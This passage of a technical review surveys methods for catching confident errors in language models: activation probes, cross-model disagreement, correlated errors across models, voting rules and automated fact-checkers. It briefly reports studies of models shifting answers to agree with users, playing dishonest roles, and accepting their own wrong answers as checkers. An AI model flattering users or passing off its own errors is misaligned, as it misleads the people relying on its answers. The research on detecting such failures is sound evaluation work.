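Yax and colleagues think the models learn to read how concentrated their own answer probabilities are, which works on any subject and appears early in training. They think the models also learn which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, as an outside observer could, but this helps only with similar questions. Reading this internal consistency of answers is like a person noticing how easily an answer comes to mind, so trained models seem to have some version of the cue that Cash and colleagues doubt chatbots possess.

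The same cue misled Koriat's students on questions that most people get wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers similar evidence for language models. It links their reported confidence more closely to how readily they commit to an answer than to whether the answer is true.

This kind of training is still worth doing because it reveals guesses without repeated sampling, even in subjects the training never covered. It can also expose repeated errors on questions similar to those a developer has already marked. A hospital could train a model on thousands of marked questions about drug interactions and expect some benefit on similar ones, but it would be risky to expect the same model to recognize its repeated errors about tax law.

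Yax and colleagues suggest that errors made with high consistency may not be detectable from the inside, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tan and colleagues' probes are evidence against the strongest version of that claim. Every error in their self-consistent training set had the same perfect agreement, so a probe could gain little by treating disagreement as a sign of error. It still reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on questions from a different set, which suggests that a model's internal activity contains some information about these errors that is not captured by its confidence and consistency.

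## Reading the model's internal states

Tan and colleagues' probes are truth probes, which predict whether an answer is true from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. It is hard to tell what a truth probe detects in these numbers. It might detect that an answer is false, that the model is unsure of it, or only that it concerns an unfamiliar name. If the model learned a false date as fact, its activations may show none of these signs.

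### Building a probe

The usual recipe, which Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) follow in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, goes like this:

1. Ask the model many questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activation at one layer and one token of each answer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. Choose the best layer and token on validation questions, then test the probe on new questions, ideally from a different dataset.

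The classifier computes a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If s is positive, the probe predicts that the answer is right.

The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, −1), and setting b to −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The probe predicts that a new answer with activation (3, 2) is right, because it scores 6 − 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, and that one with activation (1, 1) is wrong, because it scores −1.5. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers call w a "truth direction". Many use logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to fit the labels and turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score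 of 1.5 becomes 0.82.

Results depend a good deal on which token's activation is read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", Orgad and colleagues read the activation at "Hartford" instead of at the end of the reply. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, this raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. Middle and later layers usually worked best.

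### What early probes learned

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for networks that recognize images. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used the idea to predict whether a statement was true, training classifiers on a language model's activations (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Burns and colleagues (2023) developed a method that needs no labels. It makes two versions of a statement, one ending in "True" and the other in "False", and looks for a direction in the model's internal states along which the two versions get opposite scores. This can fail without warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that a direction can meet this requirement perfectly by reflecting only which word came last. The method therefore has to remove the average difference between the internal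 states for the two versions first.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that in larger models, the difference between averages classified statements about as well as logistic regression. They also warned that some earlier probes might have learned features that only correlate with truth in the training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an example. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to zero, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that only detected whether two names belong together would behave this way, because it would accept both "Krasnodar is in Russia" and "Krasnodar is not in Russia". The problem went away in the middle layers.

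Wording can mislead a probe too. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can do well by measuring length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, prevent this by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word is correct. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so length alone doesn't predict whether the word is correct.

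They trained these probes on TriviaQA, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on two other sets of questions. There the probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 and beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. On new TriviaQA questions, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts that work only on TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

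Bhandari and colleagues got their best results from small neural networks and conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels may make that missing part look larger than it is, because whether the added word is correct depends on the combination of the word and the answer, and a linear probe can't detect that combination unless the model has already computed it.

### Right answers that a model recognizes but doesn't give

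A model may register that "1887" is doubtful without having any record of 1878. To test for knowledge of the right answer, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare different answers to the same question:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

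One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones to rank, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Token probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such errors could easily count as persistent in Kim and colleagues'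 rephrasing test.

A preference for likely answers can't explain that result. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe with the model's top answer as the right example and a high-temperature sample as the wrong one, so the probe could have learned to favour likely answers. If it had learned only that, it would have ranked these very unlikely answers near the bottom.

Hidden knowledge is harder to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%, so the probe often missed correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those answers were lucky guesses.

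### Using a probe on other tasks

A probe would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody has checked. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat a score based on output probabilities, which needs no training. When they did, the two datasets usually involved similar tasks, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models encode several separate notions of truth.

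In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply that poor transfer doesn't show that there is no general truth direction, because a probe trained on one task may fail to find it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the same probes were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user or was told to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the tasks together did well on all of them.

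Someone building a probe should therefore train it on varied questions and still test it on the subject it will be used on. Changing the prompt seems to matter less than changing the task. When Simhi and colleagues trained a probe with one kind of prompt to detect errors on known facts, its performance fell by less than 5% with the other kinds.

### Falsehoods the model has learned as fact

A probe's training labels describe the world, but its input comes only from the model. It can expose an error only if the model represents the right answer somewhere, or represents its own answer as doubtful. Suppose a model knows the capital of Australia but learned from a faulty reference work that a museum opened in 1887, when it really opened in 1878:

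| Statement | True | Model treats it as true | Familiar from text or popular belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | No | Yes |
| The museum opened in 1887 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The museum opened in 1878 | Yes | No | No |

The statement about Sydney can distinguish a probe that tracks the model's beliefs from one that tracks familiarity or popular opinion. Only the statements about the museum can distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks the model's beliefs, which would get both of them wrong. Many tests contain few statements that the model is wrong about, and some exclude them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards questions on which the model's normal answer is wrong. That makes sense in a study of lying, but even a perfect score on such a test doesn't show that a probe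 can detect sincere errors.

Some evidence suggests that truth probes measure more than popular opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they did not. The direction separating the two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. However, modern text often describes old beliefs as mistaken, so the model could have learned that they were false. This result may not hold for falsehoods that the model's training text still repeats as fact.

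*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements detect the model's belief, which can differ from the truth. The probe readings predicted when a model would retract an answer, so they would help with answers the model already doubts.

The most direct evidence for the limit comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say that Obama was born there, using much the same process by which it recalls true facts about Obama. To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. They then tested how well detectors could tell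 each kind of error from right answers. The AUROCs for Llama 3 8B were:

| Detector | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Associated errors made up about 14% of answers on the most popular subjects and 1% on the least popular, so they may be common in everyday use. Orgad and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained probes to recognize types of error. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions where a model gave many different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

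Still, 0.69 is well above chance, and Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe read only the final layer, which is often not the best layer to probe. Tan and colleagues' probes did as well or better on errors that the model repeated across sixteen answers. An associated error also may not be a learned falsehood, since a model that outputs Chicago may well have Honolulu stored too.

Gorbett and colleagues offer the best opposing evidence. They had 15 models judge claims, kept the half each model was most confident about, and compared a probe with the model's own confidence. On TruthfulQA, which is full of popular misconceptions, 39% of these confident judgements were wrong. The probes' AUROC exceeded that of the models' confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how the probe was fitted. On three other datasets, where the models were usually right when confident, the median gain was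 between 0.01 and 0.12.

That result could have explanations other than the probes detecting misconceptions. Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on other TruthfulQA questions, so the probes could have learned how that benchmark words its false answers. The models also had to judge each claim with a yes or no, without the chat format or any reasoning, which may have made their confidence less informative than usual. For the largest model, Llama 405B, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.06. Because so many pages debunk famous misconceptions, a model that repeats one was probably trained on the correction too.

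The same could be true of the museum. If a few pages in the training text gave 1878, the model might represent some doubt about 1887 even while repeating it every time. If every page gave 1887, there would probably be no doubt for a probe to detect. Neither Cheang and colleagues nor Gorbett and colleagues traced errors back to the training text, so their results can't separate these cases. Retraining a model on false documents allows a cleaner test, because the tester knows exactly which falsehood the model has learned.

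### When a probe is worth building

Probes require access to activations, so a model's developer or anyone running an open model can use them, but ordinary users of a closed chatbot can't. Training a probe also requires marked answers, though Gekhman and colleagues found that 1,000 training questions worked nearly as well as 2,000. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation and doesn't require the model to answer again.

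Activations may add little to signals that are easier to obtain. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used the models' outputs. AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by less than 0.005 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database. On that task, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the two models. Kazei found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the question, which was within the noise.

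A probe with a high AUROC may therefore have learned mostly which questions are hard. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predicting correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do.

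Probes also look promising when a false document misleads a model that would otherwise answer correctly. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote the passages supplied with questions to include plausible falsehoods. The models often became confidently wrong on questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage. Across the experiments, probes detected unreliable answers better than uncertainty scores did. When a passage misleads a model this way, the right answer is still in the weights, so a probe has something to detect.

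In the invented audit of 1,000 answers, a probe would have to find 60 errors among 760 confident answers. Assume that its scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and that the developer accepts flagging 70 of the 700 right ones. The probe would then catch about 46 of the errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but only about 22 with an AUROC of 0.75, which is more typical for self-consistent errors. In the second case, someone who checked all 92 flagged answers would find about three times as many errors as in 92 confident answers picked at random, but would miss the other 38.

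## Comparing answers across different models

A probe can't expose a false date if the model's activations represent it exactly as they would a true one. A second model might, because a different company trained it on somewhat different text. If it learned that the museum opened in 1878, its answer will conflict with the first model's 1887. A second model can help even if it never learned the date, because there are many wrong dates and two models that are guessing will usually give different ones, while two that learned the correct date will agree. Sampling the first model again offers neither benefit, since every sample comes from the same weights.

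When two models give conflicting dates, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Agreement is stronger evidence that a date is correct if the models tend to make different errors.

### Subtracting one similarity from another

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare only the text of the answers, so their method also works with closed chatbots:

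1. Sample n answers from the model being tested, and n from each of m other models.
2. Use a separate program to measure the similarity s of any two answers. It is 1 for identical answers and lower for answers with different meanings.
3. Average s over all pairs of the tested model's own answers r:

   self-similarity = (1/n²) Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, rⱼ)

4. Average s over all pairs of one answer from the tested model and one from another model i:

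   cross-similarity = (1/mn²) Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ s(rₖ, rⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

5. Compute three scores:

   own variation = 1 − self-similarity

   disagreement = self-similarity − cross-similarity

   total = own variation + disagreement = 1 − cross-similarity

Hamidieh and colleagues call these aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. Suppose a model answers "1887" every time. Its self-similarity is 1, so its own variation is zero and it looks certain. If the other models give various other dates and the cross-similarity is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4. When all the models give the same right answer, disagreement is close to zero. Self-similarity cancels out in the total, which therefore depends only on how far the model's answers are from those of the other models.

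The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, ranging from trivia to translation. To examine confident errors, it pooled the tasks and kept the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least. Among these, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The study shows this in a chart without an AUROC, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors a disagreement threshold would catch.

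Disagreement between models is a poor detector of wrong answers by itself when a model's own answers vary a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for variation among the model's own answers and 0.78 for the sum of the two. Over all models and tasks, using the sum instead of the model's own variation raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger models on SimpleQA, where using the sum raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using more models needn't require more answers, because the main comparison used two answers from each of five models against ten from one.

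On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, the average rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, which makes correct answers differ too. Another possible reason is that different models tend to share popular misconceptions.

### Having a second model read the answer

Gorbett and Jana use a cheaper method. The first model writes one answer, and the second processes the question and that answer in a single pass without writing anything. This gives the probability pₜ that the second model would have assigned to each of the answer's T tokens. Then

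cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

This perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean used earlier for token probability, but with the second model's probabilities in place of the first's. In Gorbett and Jana's example, Llama-3-8B generates the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. A probability of 0.02 would give a perplexity of 50, while a probability of 0.9 would give about 1.1. The same pass also gives cross-model entropy, which measures how widely the second model spreads its probability at each position, regardless of what the first model generated there.

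The tests covered 15 pairs of small models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy, and did better in 12 of the 15 pairs. The gap was widest when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.90 for cross-model perplexity and 0.50 for entropy. These figures cover all errors, including those the first model made with low confidence, which can often be detected from its own signals.

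On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's entropy did slightly better (0.779 against 0.750). A known weakness of perplexity is that the second model may assign a low probability to a right answer because it would have worded the answer differently. This matters less when the answer is one of four given options.

A developer who can afford it should have the second model answer the question itself. Gorbett and Jana compared the methods on pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points. The mean AUROCs were:

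| Use of the second model | MMLU | Trivia, no passage | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the answer is true | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Answers the question, then a program compares | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking these small models for a verdict was close to useless. Stronger models may well give better verdicts, but comparing two separate answers doesn't require one.

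Perplexity can also fail badly. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia, AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the second model failing in the same way as the first, which makes the signal disappear.

### Models often make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often models choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

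When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, rising to about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Some of that rise could come from faulty answer keys, because two accurate models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

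Ding found the same pattern in a small test of stronger models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions from GPQA, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model picks each letter. Both models also repeated these shared wrong answers in most of their samples, so measuring each model's consistency would not have revealed the errors.

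Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

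Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. This conclusion is a little harsh, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and would be a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. The vote also gave Command R, which was 57.7% accurate, the same weight as Gemini. Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the test. Several of the hardest questions relied on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling issued after the models' training. Models also tended to avoid options such as "both" and "none of the above".

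Shared misconceptions probably explain much of the rest. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions, using Wikipedia to estimate how popular each option was. The models favored popular wrong options most strongly on questions designed as traps. A model choosing Sydney as Australia's capital would fit this pattern, and a second model with the same preference for famous names would agree with the wrong answer.

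### Why the overlap can be 10% or 60%

Tan and colleagues found less overlap between models, with only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurring as self-consistent errors in another. Much of the difference comes from the type of question. Tan and colleagues used open questions, where a model that doesn't know a date could give hundreds of wrong ones. A four-option test has only three wrong answers, and a true-or-false test has one, so two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim always agree.

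Multiple-choice tests can also create agreement that has nothing to do with the subject. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Two models that favor the same letter will make some of the same errors because of that habit.

The percentages also have different denominators. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that counting only questions on which every model is wrong captures the worst case for a group of models. To learn whether a second model shares the first one's error, only the first needs to be wrong. Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong, and the second does this on the same questions (the numbers are invented):

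| Second model's answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right | 60 |
| Wrong, but different from the first model's | 16 |
| Same wrong answer, in some samples only | 12 |
| Same wrong answer, in every sample | 12 |

Kim, Garg and colleagues would divide the 24 matching answers by the 40 that both models got wrong, and report 60%. Tan and colleagues count a match only if the second model repeats the error every time, and they divide by all 100, which gives 12%. The relevant figure for someone using the second model as a check is roughly 24%, or a little less if that model answers only once, because it may happen to give a different answer.

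Neither published figure applies directly to everyday chatbot use. Most questions there are open-ended, which should keep the overlap in errors low. But the newest models are more accurate than most of the models studied, and accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Tan and colleagues' second model was also five times the size of the first, which probably helped it avoid the first one's mistakes.

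### What a second model adds to the audit

In the audit of 1,000 answers, the first model gave 760 confident answers, of which 60 were wrong. Suppose a second model answers the same questions, and the auditor flags every answer on which the two differ. Assume that it differs on 8% of the 700 right answers. The outcome then depends on how many of the 60 errors it shares:

| | Shares 10% of the errors | Shares 60% of the errors |
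|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 54 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 36 |
| Right answers flagged | 56 | 56 |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 49% | 30% |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 0.9% | 5.3% |

In the first case, someone who investigates 110 answers finds nearly all the confident errors, whereas the probe with an AUROC of 0.75 found 22 and raised 70 false alarms. In the second case, the error rate among the remaining answers falls only from 7.9% to 5.3%, and a reader who takes agreement as confirmation may trust the 36 errors that remain more than before.

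Assuming that the two models share 60% of the errors is pessimistic. If models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time, as on Helm, the second model would have to get all 60 questions wrong to share 36 of the errors. The result also depends on the assumption that the second model differs on 8% of the right answers. A weaker model that differed on 30% of them would raise 210 false alarms, and even if it still caught 54 errors, only about one in five flagged answers would be wrong.

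### When most of the models are wrong

When most models share an error, a vote will return it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way around a similar problem in crowds of people. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular one.

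Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no probably know about Harrisburg, and they also expect to be in the minority. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 90% will do so, while 35% say no and predict 70%. The average prediction is then

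0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%

People expected 83% of the votes to be "yes", but only 65% were, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have worked, because "yes" and "no" voters were about equally confident. This fits Koriat's finding that people are seldom less confident when the majority answer is wrong.

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital, and 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% say so. People know both figures but not which world they are in, so they predict a figure between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, lower than predicted, which indicates that Philadelphia is not the capital.

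Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The rule depends on some people having better evidence, so it can't correct an error when all the evidence is misleading.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models and found that it did worse than a simple vote. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, the vote scored 85.1% and the rule 79.9%. The paper's own "inverse" version of the rule, which calculates the expected votes as if each of the other models had given a different answer from its actual one, scored 90.5%.

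Ai and colleagues tested a modified version of the original rule. They estimated the expected votes from how often the models' answers coincided across many questions, rather than asking the models to predict one another's answers. Their proof also assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, the models' errors are independent. This assumption excludes the cases the rule was designed for, in which many voters share a misleading idea. Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of this kind of bias than people do, but the leaderboard results suggest that models still have a lot of it.

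Their real data include a harder test: 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of four models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote got 17.2% right and the inverse rule 18.7%. Their best method, which weights votes by accuracy, reached 24.8%. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, its weight is

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5, so the better model can outvote two of the weaker ones. This should help in cases like the Colombian test, where weak models counted as much as strong ones. But the method still got three quarters of the hard questions wrong. Better ways of counting votes seem to recover only a small part of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

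### Choosing the second model

Many developers would pick a second model from a different company and assume that this makes its errors different. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for judging how much this helps when two models decide whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

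Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.36 for probes on two models from the same family. At that correlation, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. For models from different families, the average correlation is 0.26, which lowers the figure to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, the figure falls to 6.3%. In this example, halving the second model's error rate helps more than changing its family.

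The benefit of changing families was even smaller in their measurements on 15 open models. With one type of probe, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may also help less than the formula implies, because its errors are likely to be more correlated with the first model's. Still, accuracy on the subject looks like the best first criterion for choosing a second model. Accuracy matters most for open questions about facts. In Gorbett and Jana's trivia tests with supporting passages, perplexity worked better as the second model's accuracy lead over the first grew, but the size of the lead made no clear difference on MMLU.

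A weaker model can still help detect a stronger model's errors. Hamidieh and colleagues found that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection on trivia even for a Qwen model with 32 billion, but with more false alarms.

It makes sense to avoid comparing near copies. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions both got wrong. But models from different companies can also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

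The safest approach is to measure the overlap on questions like those the model will face. An auditor would measure the share of the first model's confident errors that the second repeats, and the share of the first model's right answers that the second contradicts. At the audit's error rate, the auditor would need to mark about 1,270 confident answers to find 100 confident errors. The questions should be open-ended if users' questions are. If they have to be multiple-choice, Ali recommends moving the options around and counting an answer as right only if the model gets it right in every position.

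An auditor can prove that two models share some errors without checking whether any of their answers are correct. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. On three sets of questions, typically between 8% and 37% of the statements two models both accepted were false, but this test could prove only 2% to 11%. The test misses errors where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent in those cases, so exposing the error requires outside evidence.

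## Checking answers against outside evidence

When two models give the same false date, nothing in their answers reveals the error, so someone has to look the date up. Automated fact-checkers do this in four steps, and they can miss a confident error at any of them. They split an answer into single claims, search for sources on each claim, judge whether the sources support or contradict it, and settle any conflicts between sources.

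### Splitting an answer into claims

A checker has to judge each claim in a sentence separately, because a sentence such as "The museum opened in 1887 and a local architect designed it" may be half right. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a program to cut the text into sentences and a language model to list the claims in each. Some of the resulting claims, such as "He has appeared in numerous films", make no sense alone. Such failures seem fairly rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 needed more context, and the model had missed three claims.

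Splitting can also alter a claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) warns that one method resolves ambiguous references from the model's memory instead of from the text, which could add a false belief to the claim. Splitting can also remove context. For example, a source may support "this drug is safe with alcohol" while a condition elsewhere in the answer makes that support irrelevant. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict, but could otherwise make no difference or do harm.

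### Finding the evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from search to verdict, using a 9-billion-parameter model as the judge. They first searched small stores of passages chosen with the help of the benchmarks' own annotations. A single search that matched both words and meanings returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. When they searched the full collections instead, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan extra searches did not recover the loss. In the small stores, this approach had used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

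When a model is confidently wrong, its search query may contain the error. Searching for "museum opened 1887" favours pages that say 1887. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas (2026) searches Wikipedia, Google and the medical database PubMed for both the claim and its negation, so that contradicting pages have a chance to appear.

### Judging what the evidence shows

A checker can have all the evidence it needs and still return the wrong verdict. With the small stores, Pavlíček and colleagues' checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judging model didn't reach a decision. In the other 18 it did, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it. For one claim, about Labor Day, the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence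 refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Other checkers reach a verdict without needing the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models judge claims and cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A checker that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". On claims drawn from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. After the first deletion, another sentence in the document may still have supported the claim, but that is less likely after four. The model was probably answering partly from memory, which doesn't help if its memory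 contains the same false date.

Training can largely remove this habit. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without it, where the correct response to the second was "not enough information". After the first deletion, this model kept about 1% of its accuracy, while a version with ordinary finetuning kept 89%. Both had scored about 96% before any deletion, so a high benchmark score doesn't show that a checker uses its sources. On climate claims, the new training was less accurate than ordinary finetuning (75% versus 84%).

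A checker may also make the same error as the model it checks, most obviously when the two are the same model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, and all six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time.

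In a narrower test, Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible feature that distinguished the answer from a rival answer, then report on that feature in a new conversation without seeing either answer. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

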